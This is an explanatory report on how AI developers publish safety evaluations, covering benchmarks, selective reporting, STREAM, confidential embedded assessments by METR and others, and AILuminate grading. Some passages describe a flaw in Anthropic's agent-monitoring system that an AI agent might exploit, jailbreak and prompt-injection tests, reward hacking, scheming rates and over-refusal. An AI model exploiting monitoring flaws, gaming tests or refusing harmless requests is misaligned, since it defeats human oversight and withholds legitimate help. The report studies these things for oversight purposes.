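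Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had listed its goals in a recruitment post, *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, as binding commitments, disclosure required by law, and evaluation that does not depend on AI companies' goodwill. In a project proposal on the funding site Manifund, it noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each use different risk thresholds, and proposed to harmonize them. CeSIA is therefore asking for more disclosure, with someone other than the companies in charge of the tests. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology center at the University of Ottawa, took a similar view, telling Global News that he had no objection to anything in the Declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

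Regulators don't guarantee safety either. Banks had regulators in 2006, and CeSIA itself says that lobbying determined the scope of their rules. A government threshold for AI could be as lenient as a company's if companies do most of the drafting. But every company would face the same threshold, and voters could hold somebody responsible for it.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Having an outsider run the tests helps only if the tests measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks do. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing".

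They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so the researchers could summarize each model's scores in a single number. This number, the first principal component of the scores, accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this number and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

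Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by another AI model, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure MT-Bench was similar to a capability test. Its scores also had a 79.8% correlation with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore report a better "alignment" score by training a larger model, without doing any extra safety work.

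These two benchmarks are rather easy to criticize because they measure whether people like a model's answers, and few people now would cite them as evidence that a model won't help with a weapon. A benchmark can still be useful if it correlates highly with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, though they could do more harm in the wrong hands. The study tested models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are several generations old, and newer models might give different correlations. Its practical advice has held up better. It found that people could not reliably guess which benchmarks would track capability, and recommended that the makers of new safety benchmarks measure and report the correlation.

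Later work suggests that benchmark makers can separate safety from general capability. In 2025 some of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that records a model's answer to a neutral question and then puts the model under pressure to contradict it. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest under pressure. A developer could not improve its honesty score on such a test just by building a bigger model, although it might still train the model to do well on the test.

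### Results from only one side of the safeguards

A report can also use a sound test but give only half of the result. FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, has made this criticism in the most detail. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that results from before or after safeguards are applied can mislead when a company publishes only one of the two.

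As in the earlier example of the 200 hacking requests, testing a model without safeguards better reflects the risk from a stolen model, while testing it with safeguards better reflects the risk from ordinary users. A test with safeguards also doesn't show why a model gives no useful help with, say, chemical weapons. The model may be refusing, or it may lack the necessary knowledge of chemistry. If it lacks the knowledge, the result is little evidence of whether the same safeguards would work on next year's more knowledgeable model.

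*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the problem with four models that companies have long since replaced, so its figures do not describe current products. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead asked each model questions from WMDP-Chem, a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge whose questions are mild enough not to set off refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

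| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judged by chemistry scores alone, GPT-4o and o1 would seem equally dangerous, although GPT-4o complied far more often. Compliance rates alone would put o1 level with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew much more and would have been more dangerous if stolen. Bowen and colleagues sorted the models using cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, but they called these cut-offs arbitrary and did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation.

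At the time, companies' own reports seldom allowed even this comparison. OpenAI reported results for o1 with and without its safeguards. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. This gave worried readers little reassurance, because Llama's weights are public and users can remove its safeguards.

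Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to give their full results to approved government bodies and to tell the public at least whether a model had crossed a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance. The public would still have to trust the company's account of the threshold unless the government body confirmed it.

### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can also mislead readers with an accurate figure. Suppose its model breaks the safety rules on 5% of a large pool of test prompts, and the developer runs ten sets of 200 prompts drawn at random from that pool. Each set should produce about ten violations, but by chance some will produce more and some fewer.

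The standard deviation, a measure of this spread, is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1 violations. The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the best set should have about 5.3 violations, a rate of 2.6%. An exact calculation, which allows for the slightly lopsided spread of the counts, gives 2.8%. A developer that publishes only that set roughly halves its apparent violation rate without changing the model. With only three sets to choose from, it could still lower the rate to about 3.7%.

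A more scrupulous rival with a true rate of 4% might run one set and publish the result. Its model would probably look more dangerous, so customers who wanted the safer model would tend to choose the less safe one.

Selective reporting can happen without anyone intending it. A team that gets a bad result may look for a fault in the test, find one, and drop the test, and it will look less hard for faults in a test that went well. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports selection of this kind in tests of general capability, where companies have tried several variants of a model on a benchmark to get a better score and have compared their models with rivals' outdated results. The paper raises the same practice in safety testing as a future possibility and does not claim to have found it there.

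### What supporters say in reply

Supporters of disclosure can concede most of this and still prefer an imperfect report to none, because outsiders can disprove a specific claim only if a company has made one. They can point to Volkswagen, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a warning about misleading corporate evidence. The company rigged the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and university researchers helped expose it by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The researchers could do this because they knew what the cars were supposed to emit and had access to them.

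Outsiders can check an AI company's claim in the same way if they can rerun the test on a released model. Supporters can also argue that critics who treat every self-reported figure as worthless give developers a reason to report nothing, or to say only that their models are safe.

The reply is much weaker for models that outsiders cannot use, and it also fails when a developer tests ten prompt sets and publishes only the best result. If a university group reran the published set, it would get the published rate. If it drew 200 new prompts, it would probably find about ten violations instead of five, but the developer could fairly answer that a gap of that size is often luck. The group could work out the true rate by running a few thousand prompts, but it still would not know that the developer had discarded nine sets.

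This changes if the report has to state how many sets the developer ran. A developer that ran ten must then either say so, which will lead readers to ask about the other nine, or lie by writing "one". A former employee or a regulator with access to the records could expose the lie, and in California a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty. Much of a reporting standard's value comes from requirements like this, which force developers to make statements that could turn out to be false.

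### The minimum a report needs

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is the most detailed proposal of this kind. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, though they expect it to extend fairly easily to areas such as cybersecurity. Several of its questions address the choices that worry critics.

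| The developer's choice | What STREAM asks the report to include |
|---|---|
| Which test to use | The threat the test is relevant to; a sample question and response |
| How to run it | The exact model version; the safeguards active during testing; the methods testers used to bring out the model's abilities |
| Where to set the pass mark | Results that would show a dangerous capability or rule it out; whether the developer registered the conditions for being wrong in advance |
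| What to print | The number of questions and runs; the margin of error; results under other test conditions |

An outsider cannot repeat the test without knowing the exact version and the active safeguards, because any difference in the result could come from a difference in the model. Without the number of runs, nobody can tell a typical result from a lucky one. The margin of error helps a careful reader even when the developer has picked its best set, because the range around five violations in 200 still includes the true rate of 5%.

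A report should give the date when the developer set the pass mark, as well as the mark itself. If a developer states before testing that a score above 50% would count as dangerous, and the model then scores 55%, the developer has to explain itself in public. If it sets the threshold after testing, it can choose 60% and report that the model passed. STREAM also calls for developers to disclose how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. These details could be revealing because testers often work under commercial deadlines.

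STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for describing a weak test perfectly. Its checklist also has no question about tests that a developer ran but left out of the report. It is too early to judge how much the standard will improve reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the standard's recommendations with three companies' reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, partly to see which ones developers might struggle to follow.

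Some of the details STREAM asks for could help an attacker, such as a sample question about making a pathogen more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave such details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and include that body's statement about what it saw. Readers would then rely less on the developer's word and more on the outside body's, which is an improvement if the body has seen enough to challenge the developer's claims and is free to publish its objections.

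## The view that some results should not be public

STREAM advises showing the most sensitive details only to an independent body. This reflects a view, shared by many supporters of disclosure, that publishing some results does more harm than good. People who want to limit publication give three reasons: test details can help attackers, reports can expose trade secrets, and staff speak more freely in confidence. The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings but did not say which of these reasons would make a finding sensitive. The choice matters because each reason applies to a different part of a report.

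### Details that help attackers

The case for secrecy is strongest in biology. To find out whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, experts write questions about the laboratory steps where amateurs usually fail, along with the correct answers. Publishing the full set would give amateurs a troubleshooting guide.

An account of a weak safeguard can also help an attacker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI agents it uses internally. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity and made it much less likely to monitor that activity. A dishonest employee could have used this information, and an AI agent might have too, since many agents can search the web.

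Once Anthropic repairs a flaw in its monitoring system, describing the flaw is much less dangerous. Computer-security researchers already follow this order. They tell a company about a hole in its software, often allow about 90 days for a fix, and then publish. No such repair is possible for a method of making a pathogen, so biological test questions may have to stay secret for good.

A test's scores can be public even if its questions are not. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and its partners kept most of the questions in their Virology Capabilities Test private but published the results. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. The results showed that the model outperformed specialists on difficult laboratory problems without showing attackers how to solve them. An attacker could use the score to choose a model,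 but if the model is on public sale, they could also find it by trying a few.

### Trade secrets

A developer also risks losing secrets when it shows its work to well-meaning outsiders. An evaluator who studies a training run may learn which methods worked and which failed, which would be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators inside a company may also overhear conversations or learn how its engineers approach a problem, and redaction cannot remove what they remember. If companies expect to lose their secrets by letting evaluators in, they will keep them out, and the public will get no outside review.

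Evaluators have their own reasons to protect secrets. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organization. Developers can also lend evaluators company laptops, forbid them to take copies away, and make them wait before joining a competitor. American banking law similarly bars some senior examiners, for one year, from paid work for a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that under strict enough rules an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

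This reason is hard to limit because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which people can monitor. A new internal design, or architecture, might be more capable but harder to monitor. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had raised this concern inside the company. Architecture is also among the secrets OpenAI guards most closely, and Anthropic does not show its own even to its most trusted evaluator.

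A developer could protect most of the secret by publishing only the facts relevant to the risk, for example that its new model does much of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. Competitors would learn something from that disclosure, but much less than from a description of the design. Without the disclosure, the public would not know that one of the main methods of oversight had become weaker.

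### Candor

An evaluator who reads only official documents will mostly learn what the company already knows and is willing to write down. According to research that Charnock and colleagues cite, staff may say more informally, including things they have not told their managers. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is useless is more willing to say so if her name will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

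Aviation has long used confidentiality for this purpose. Since 1976 NASA has run a system through which pilots and others can report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes details that could identify the people involved and puts many of the reports in a public database, where other pilots can learn what went wrong. The same approach would let an AI evaluator publish what staff said about a safeguard without saying who said it.

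Employees often have more to fear from their employer than from the public, so a promise of confidentiality does little to protect them if the employer can find out who spoke. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers, said the company told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they feared that the way the company had talked about the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly. Whoever is right, a cautious employee would now probably hesitate to talk to an evaluator.

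### Telling fewer people

A developer that has good reason not to publish a result can still give it to someone who can use it. Laws in California and the European Union already require some reports to go only to officials, who can see details that would be dangerous to publish and can compare companies. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, but its emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of safety incidents every year from 2027.

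Other developers can sometimes act faster than a government. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one member finds a phrasing that defeats its model's safeguards, for example, it can warn the others before attackers try it on their models. The agreement should make it easier for competitors to exchange detailed information in private, which Cotra described as difficult. But developers outside the Forum don't get the warnings, and the public cannot tell how much the members share.

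In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators go into a company and see its internal systems, documents and staff. Banks have long been examined this way, and the American regulator keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest ones. In March 2026 METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems by sending one person to Anthropic for three weeks. METR reported a bug that left some of Anthropic's agents unmonitored, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. The repair made Anthropic's systems safer without the public needing to know about the bug.

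### What evaluators could publish

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication for an embedded assessment. They assume that the developer sees the full findings in every case.

| What evaluators publish | What the public gets | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even the fact that a review took place | Almost nothing beyond the review itself |
| A statement that a review took place | The developer's name, and the purpose and dates of the review | Little, because the findings stay private |
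| A summary report | The main findings and recommendations, what evaluators could see, and the limits of the review | Possible embarrassment and legal risk; staff time to check for secrets |
| A detailed report | All of that, with the methods, evidence, reasoning and open questions | More checking; a greater risk of exposing secrets or weaknesses |

The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but the evaluators would have the final say over everything else. The developer would also publish the recommendations it meant to adopt and its plan for adopting them.

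An agreement could attract reluctant developers with an exit clause that lets a developer see the findings and then block their publication. In the version Charnock and colleagues describe, the public would still learn that the review had taken place. This condition matters because of the unravelling argument. If ten developers host reviews and three block the findings, attentive readers will suspect those three. If the three could also conceal their reviews, readers would see seven good reports and have no reason to suspect anyone. Even with the condition, a developer could say it had blocked a report to protect trade secrets, and readers could not tell whether that was true.

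### The dispute of October 2026

The heads of the two companies at the center of the dispute had at first promised evaluators a good deal of freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside reviewers should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI backed "editorial independence" for assessors.

But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, and were still seeking it as late as October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take their secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and forbidding anyone to be embedded at two developers at once. One of the sources said Anthropic's position seemed to have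 shifted by October 8.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

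Both companies could therefore describe their evaluators as independent while keeping much control over them. A contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the developer has something close to a veto over publication. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack, removing anything that was not already public except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

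Anthropic announced narrower terms for METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in categories that the two agreed on beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

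These terms are a large improvement on earlier practice. METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its October 2025 review of how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open-weight models for dangerous uses. But METR is so far the only evaluator with the new terms. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Amodei's promise was about embedded evaluators, so it may not cover a narrow review like SecureBio's.

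### Who sees the findings at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine.

| Assessor | Subject | Who will see the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI; the public, through two reports with possible redactions |
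| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI; the public, if METR's work is part of the public reporting OpenAI has promised |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its trained models behave as intended | OpenAI; the public, on the same condition |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it finds |

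Apollo's terms are described in the most detail. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's announcement that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo may not publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor fails every weekend, and the logs Apollo can see do not show it, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps one employee's mistaken remark out of a public report, but it gives the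 company control over the kind of information that confidential interviews are supposed to produce.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the station's partner NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages either. This is considerably less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

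The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may leave the public with less information. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed this voluntary agreement in September 2026. Each company is to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

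The companies later agreed to dates for this, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by the same January date. None of these steps involves publishing the auditor's findings. The audits may still be useful, because a board committee can force changes that a newspaper reader can't. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the Accord, and in its case the public should see at least some of the results.

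### Trust from people who never see the findings

Critics of confidentiality reply that a finding cannot earn the trust of people who never see it. A company that announces only that outside experts have examined its new model could do so after a good review or a terrible one. Readers therefore learn little about the model from the announcement, unless the company's willingness to invite experts is a good sign. It may be only a weak sign, since Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a favorable result. They also warn that announcing a review without its findings could create a false sense of security.

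The public might instead trust evaluators to speak up if they found something alarming. This would be easier if evaluators did not depend on the companies they examine. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

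Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the same objection to OpenAI's November agreements, which give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors may investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the terms it criticizes come largely from the companies' own announcements. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter with minimum conditions for outside evaluation. The signatories want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation.

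The critics are right about trust, but a secret review can still make a model safer, as METR's work at Anthropic did. Secrecy becomes a problem when a company cites the review to argue its case in public. If it tells legislators not to worry because experts have checked its systems, the legislators can fairly ask to see what the experts said.

### Marking what is missing

A public report can answer much of this objection by leaving out the sensitive parts, as long as readers can see where something is missing and why. Suppose evaluators find four ways to get past a developer's monitoring system, and the developer has fixed three. The evaluators could describe those three in full and then write, "We have removed a description of the fourth because the developer is still fixing it. It is as serious as the others." Readers would know how many weaknesses there were and that one remained, but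 an attacker would not learn what it was. The evaluators could publish the missing description after the repair.

It helps if someone who has read the full text says whether the redactions were fair. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property. It judged, with a reservation about one passage, that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. One report is a small sample, but it suggests that a developer can often keep its trade secrets without hiding much that matters to safety.

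METR also examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It didn't need the companies' approval to publish the report, and stated at the top that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is short and reveals no secrets, but it doesn't show readers where each cut was, so they depend on METR's judgment of what was important.

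OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood gave the public less information. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

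Even when a report marks every redaction, readers have to trust the evaluator about what was removed, and the developer usually chose the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues propose that in serious cases, if the developer has failed to deal with a problem, the evaluator could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. Officials could then judge whether the redacted passages contained trade secrets or unfavorable findings.

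## Can results from different developers be compared?

A buyer may not be able to tell which of two models is safer, even from unredacted reports. Suppose one developer reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, and another reports 95%. If each company wrote its own requests, the second may have written harder ones. The common format promised in the Paris Declaration would put both figures in the same table without making them comparable.

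Developers could avoid this problem by using the same test. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, is one of the most ambitious attempts at a shared test, and its makers have been unusually open about its faults. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) grew out of their list of flaws in the 2024 pilot version that could give people a false sense of safety.

### How AILuminate works

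MLCommons released the first full version of its LLM safety benchmark in December 2024. The organization's president, Peter Mattson, said at the time that companies had "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

The benchmark covers 12 hazards. Five could lead to physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Five others are mostly non-physical: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialized advice, are hazards only in some products.

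*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the grading rules. For example, a chatbot may describe a crime but may not help anyone commit it. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice generally passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and graders ignore whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that recommended the wrong dose of a medicine and told the user to check with a doctor would therefore pass.

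MLCommons paid suppliers to write 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for official tests, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks plainly, and others imitate someone who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and has others in reserve to replace them. Ghosh and colleagues say that a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, but MLCommons says on its website that all 12,000 practice prompts are public.

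A group of AI models grades each system's 12,000 answers because people would be slow and inconsistent. Humans check a small share. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that human raters had labeled. It keeps the exact combination of models secret because a developer could otherwise build the same combination into its product, block every answer the models would flag, and get a perfect score.

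A system's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge flags. MLCommons converts this into one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with a reference rate. The reference rate is the second-lowest score among open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The last column below assumes a reference rate of 4%.

| Grade | Rule | Flagged answers out of 12,000 |
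|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–240 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate | 241–719 |
| Fair | From one and a half to three times the reference rate | 720–1,439 |
| Poor | At least three times the reference rate | 1,440 or more |

A grade of "Good" means that a system is about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download. If small models become safer, a system could fall from Good to Fair even if its violation rate stays the same, so grades are a poor way to compare a system tested in 2024 with one tested in 2027.

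### When the judge is wrong

Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that this affects the grades much less than the scores because the judge raises the same false alarms for the reference models, but this is only partly right. Suppose the judge misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, and the reference model's true violation rate is 2%.

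| True violation rate | Rate the judge reports | Grade the system deserves | Grade it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | Excellent | Good |
| 1% | 3.9% | Very Good | Good |
| 2% | 4.8% | Good | Good |
| 6% | 8.5% | Poor | Fair |

These error rates are invented, and the real ones may be lower. But false alarms always move systems' scores closer to the reference model's, which makes good and bad systems look more alike. They also put the top grade out of reach, because even a flawless system could expect an Excellent only if the judge wrongly flagged at most one harmless answer in a thousand. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error around a score can span more than one grade.

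### What the results show

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems, all built on models from 2024. None got Excellent. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight models Gemma 2 9B (Google) and Phi 3.5 MoE (Microsoft) got Very Good. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the eight that got Good. Two Mistral models got Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. OLMo, a research model, got Poor.

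Buyers can learn little from these grades about the models on sale now. MLCommons added French to AILuminate in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025), but in mid-2026 it still listed version 1.0 as its English safety test.

MLCommons has also published a draft test of how systems hold up under jailbreaks. Testers give each system ordinary AILuminate prompts, then use jailbreak techniques to try to get past its safeguards. In *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades. The other four kept their grade but still scored lower than they had without an attack.

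No system scored above Good in the jailbreak test. On the published charts, Good covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system could fail against more than one attack in five and still be graded Good. MLCommons does not name the systems, in line with its policy for unfinished benchmarks, so nobody can use the results to choose between developers.

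AILuminate also does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would break no rules. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning their systems to refuse the tested topics, and may exclude those that do. Another remedy is to measure excessive caution directly. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of safeguards against weapons, terrorism and financial crime, pairs each of its roughly 1,010 dangerous prompts with a harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless ones.

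### How many prompts a ranking needs

Suppose two developers each test a model on 1,000 prompts, drawn independently from the same large pool. Model A breaks the rules 20 times, or 2%, and model B 30 times, or 3%. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much it would vary by luck if they repeated the tests, is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points.

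The one-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so it is too small to rank the models being compared. With 12,000 prompts per model, the standard error falls to 0.2 points and the same gap is about 5 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

AILuminate's overall grade is based on 12,000 prompts, but its grade for each hazard is based on only 1,000. A company choosing a chatbot for teenagers might care most about the self-harm grade, which is based on the smaller sample.

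Long rankings make the problem worse. If ten models all had a true violation rate of 2.5%, and each was tested on its own 1,000 prompts, the lowest measured rate would average about 1.7% and the highest about 3.3%. Somebody would probably report that the model with the lowest rate was twice as safe as the one with the highest, even though the difference was due to chance.

Giving every model the same prompts can make comparisons more reliable. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, which the company retired in January 2025, did this by ranking models on their number of violations across 1,000 prompts. Suppose models A and B face the same 1,000 prompts, and A's 20 failures are all among B's 30. The models differ on only ten prompts, and A did better on all ten. If they were equally safe, a result this one-sided would happen by luck only about once in 500 tries. But if A and B failed on entirely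 different prompts, using the same test set would not make the gap more convincing. A tester could show which case applies by publishing the number of prompts both models failed, without revealing the prompts.

The number of prompts can also overstate how much a test covers. AILuminate's suppliers were allowed to write some prompts as variants of others. If all the prompts came in groups of ten near-identical variants, 12,000 prompts would provide little more information than 1,200 distinct ones.

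This problem is more severe in a newer set of public tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many developers on 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the much larger gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

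Google did much better on another of the tracker's benchmarks, which measures whether attackers can hijack a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hijacking rates, at 2.3% and 2.5%. A developer's place in a safety ranking can therefore depend heavily on which risk and which of its models the ranking covers.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

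In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal tests on the other's public models as well as their own, and both published their findings on August 27. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the filters would not interfere with the tests.

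OpenAI (2025) tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, got facts right, avoided scheming and followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted. The Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates.

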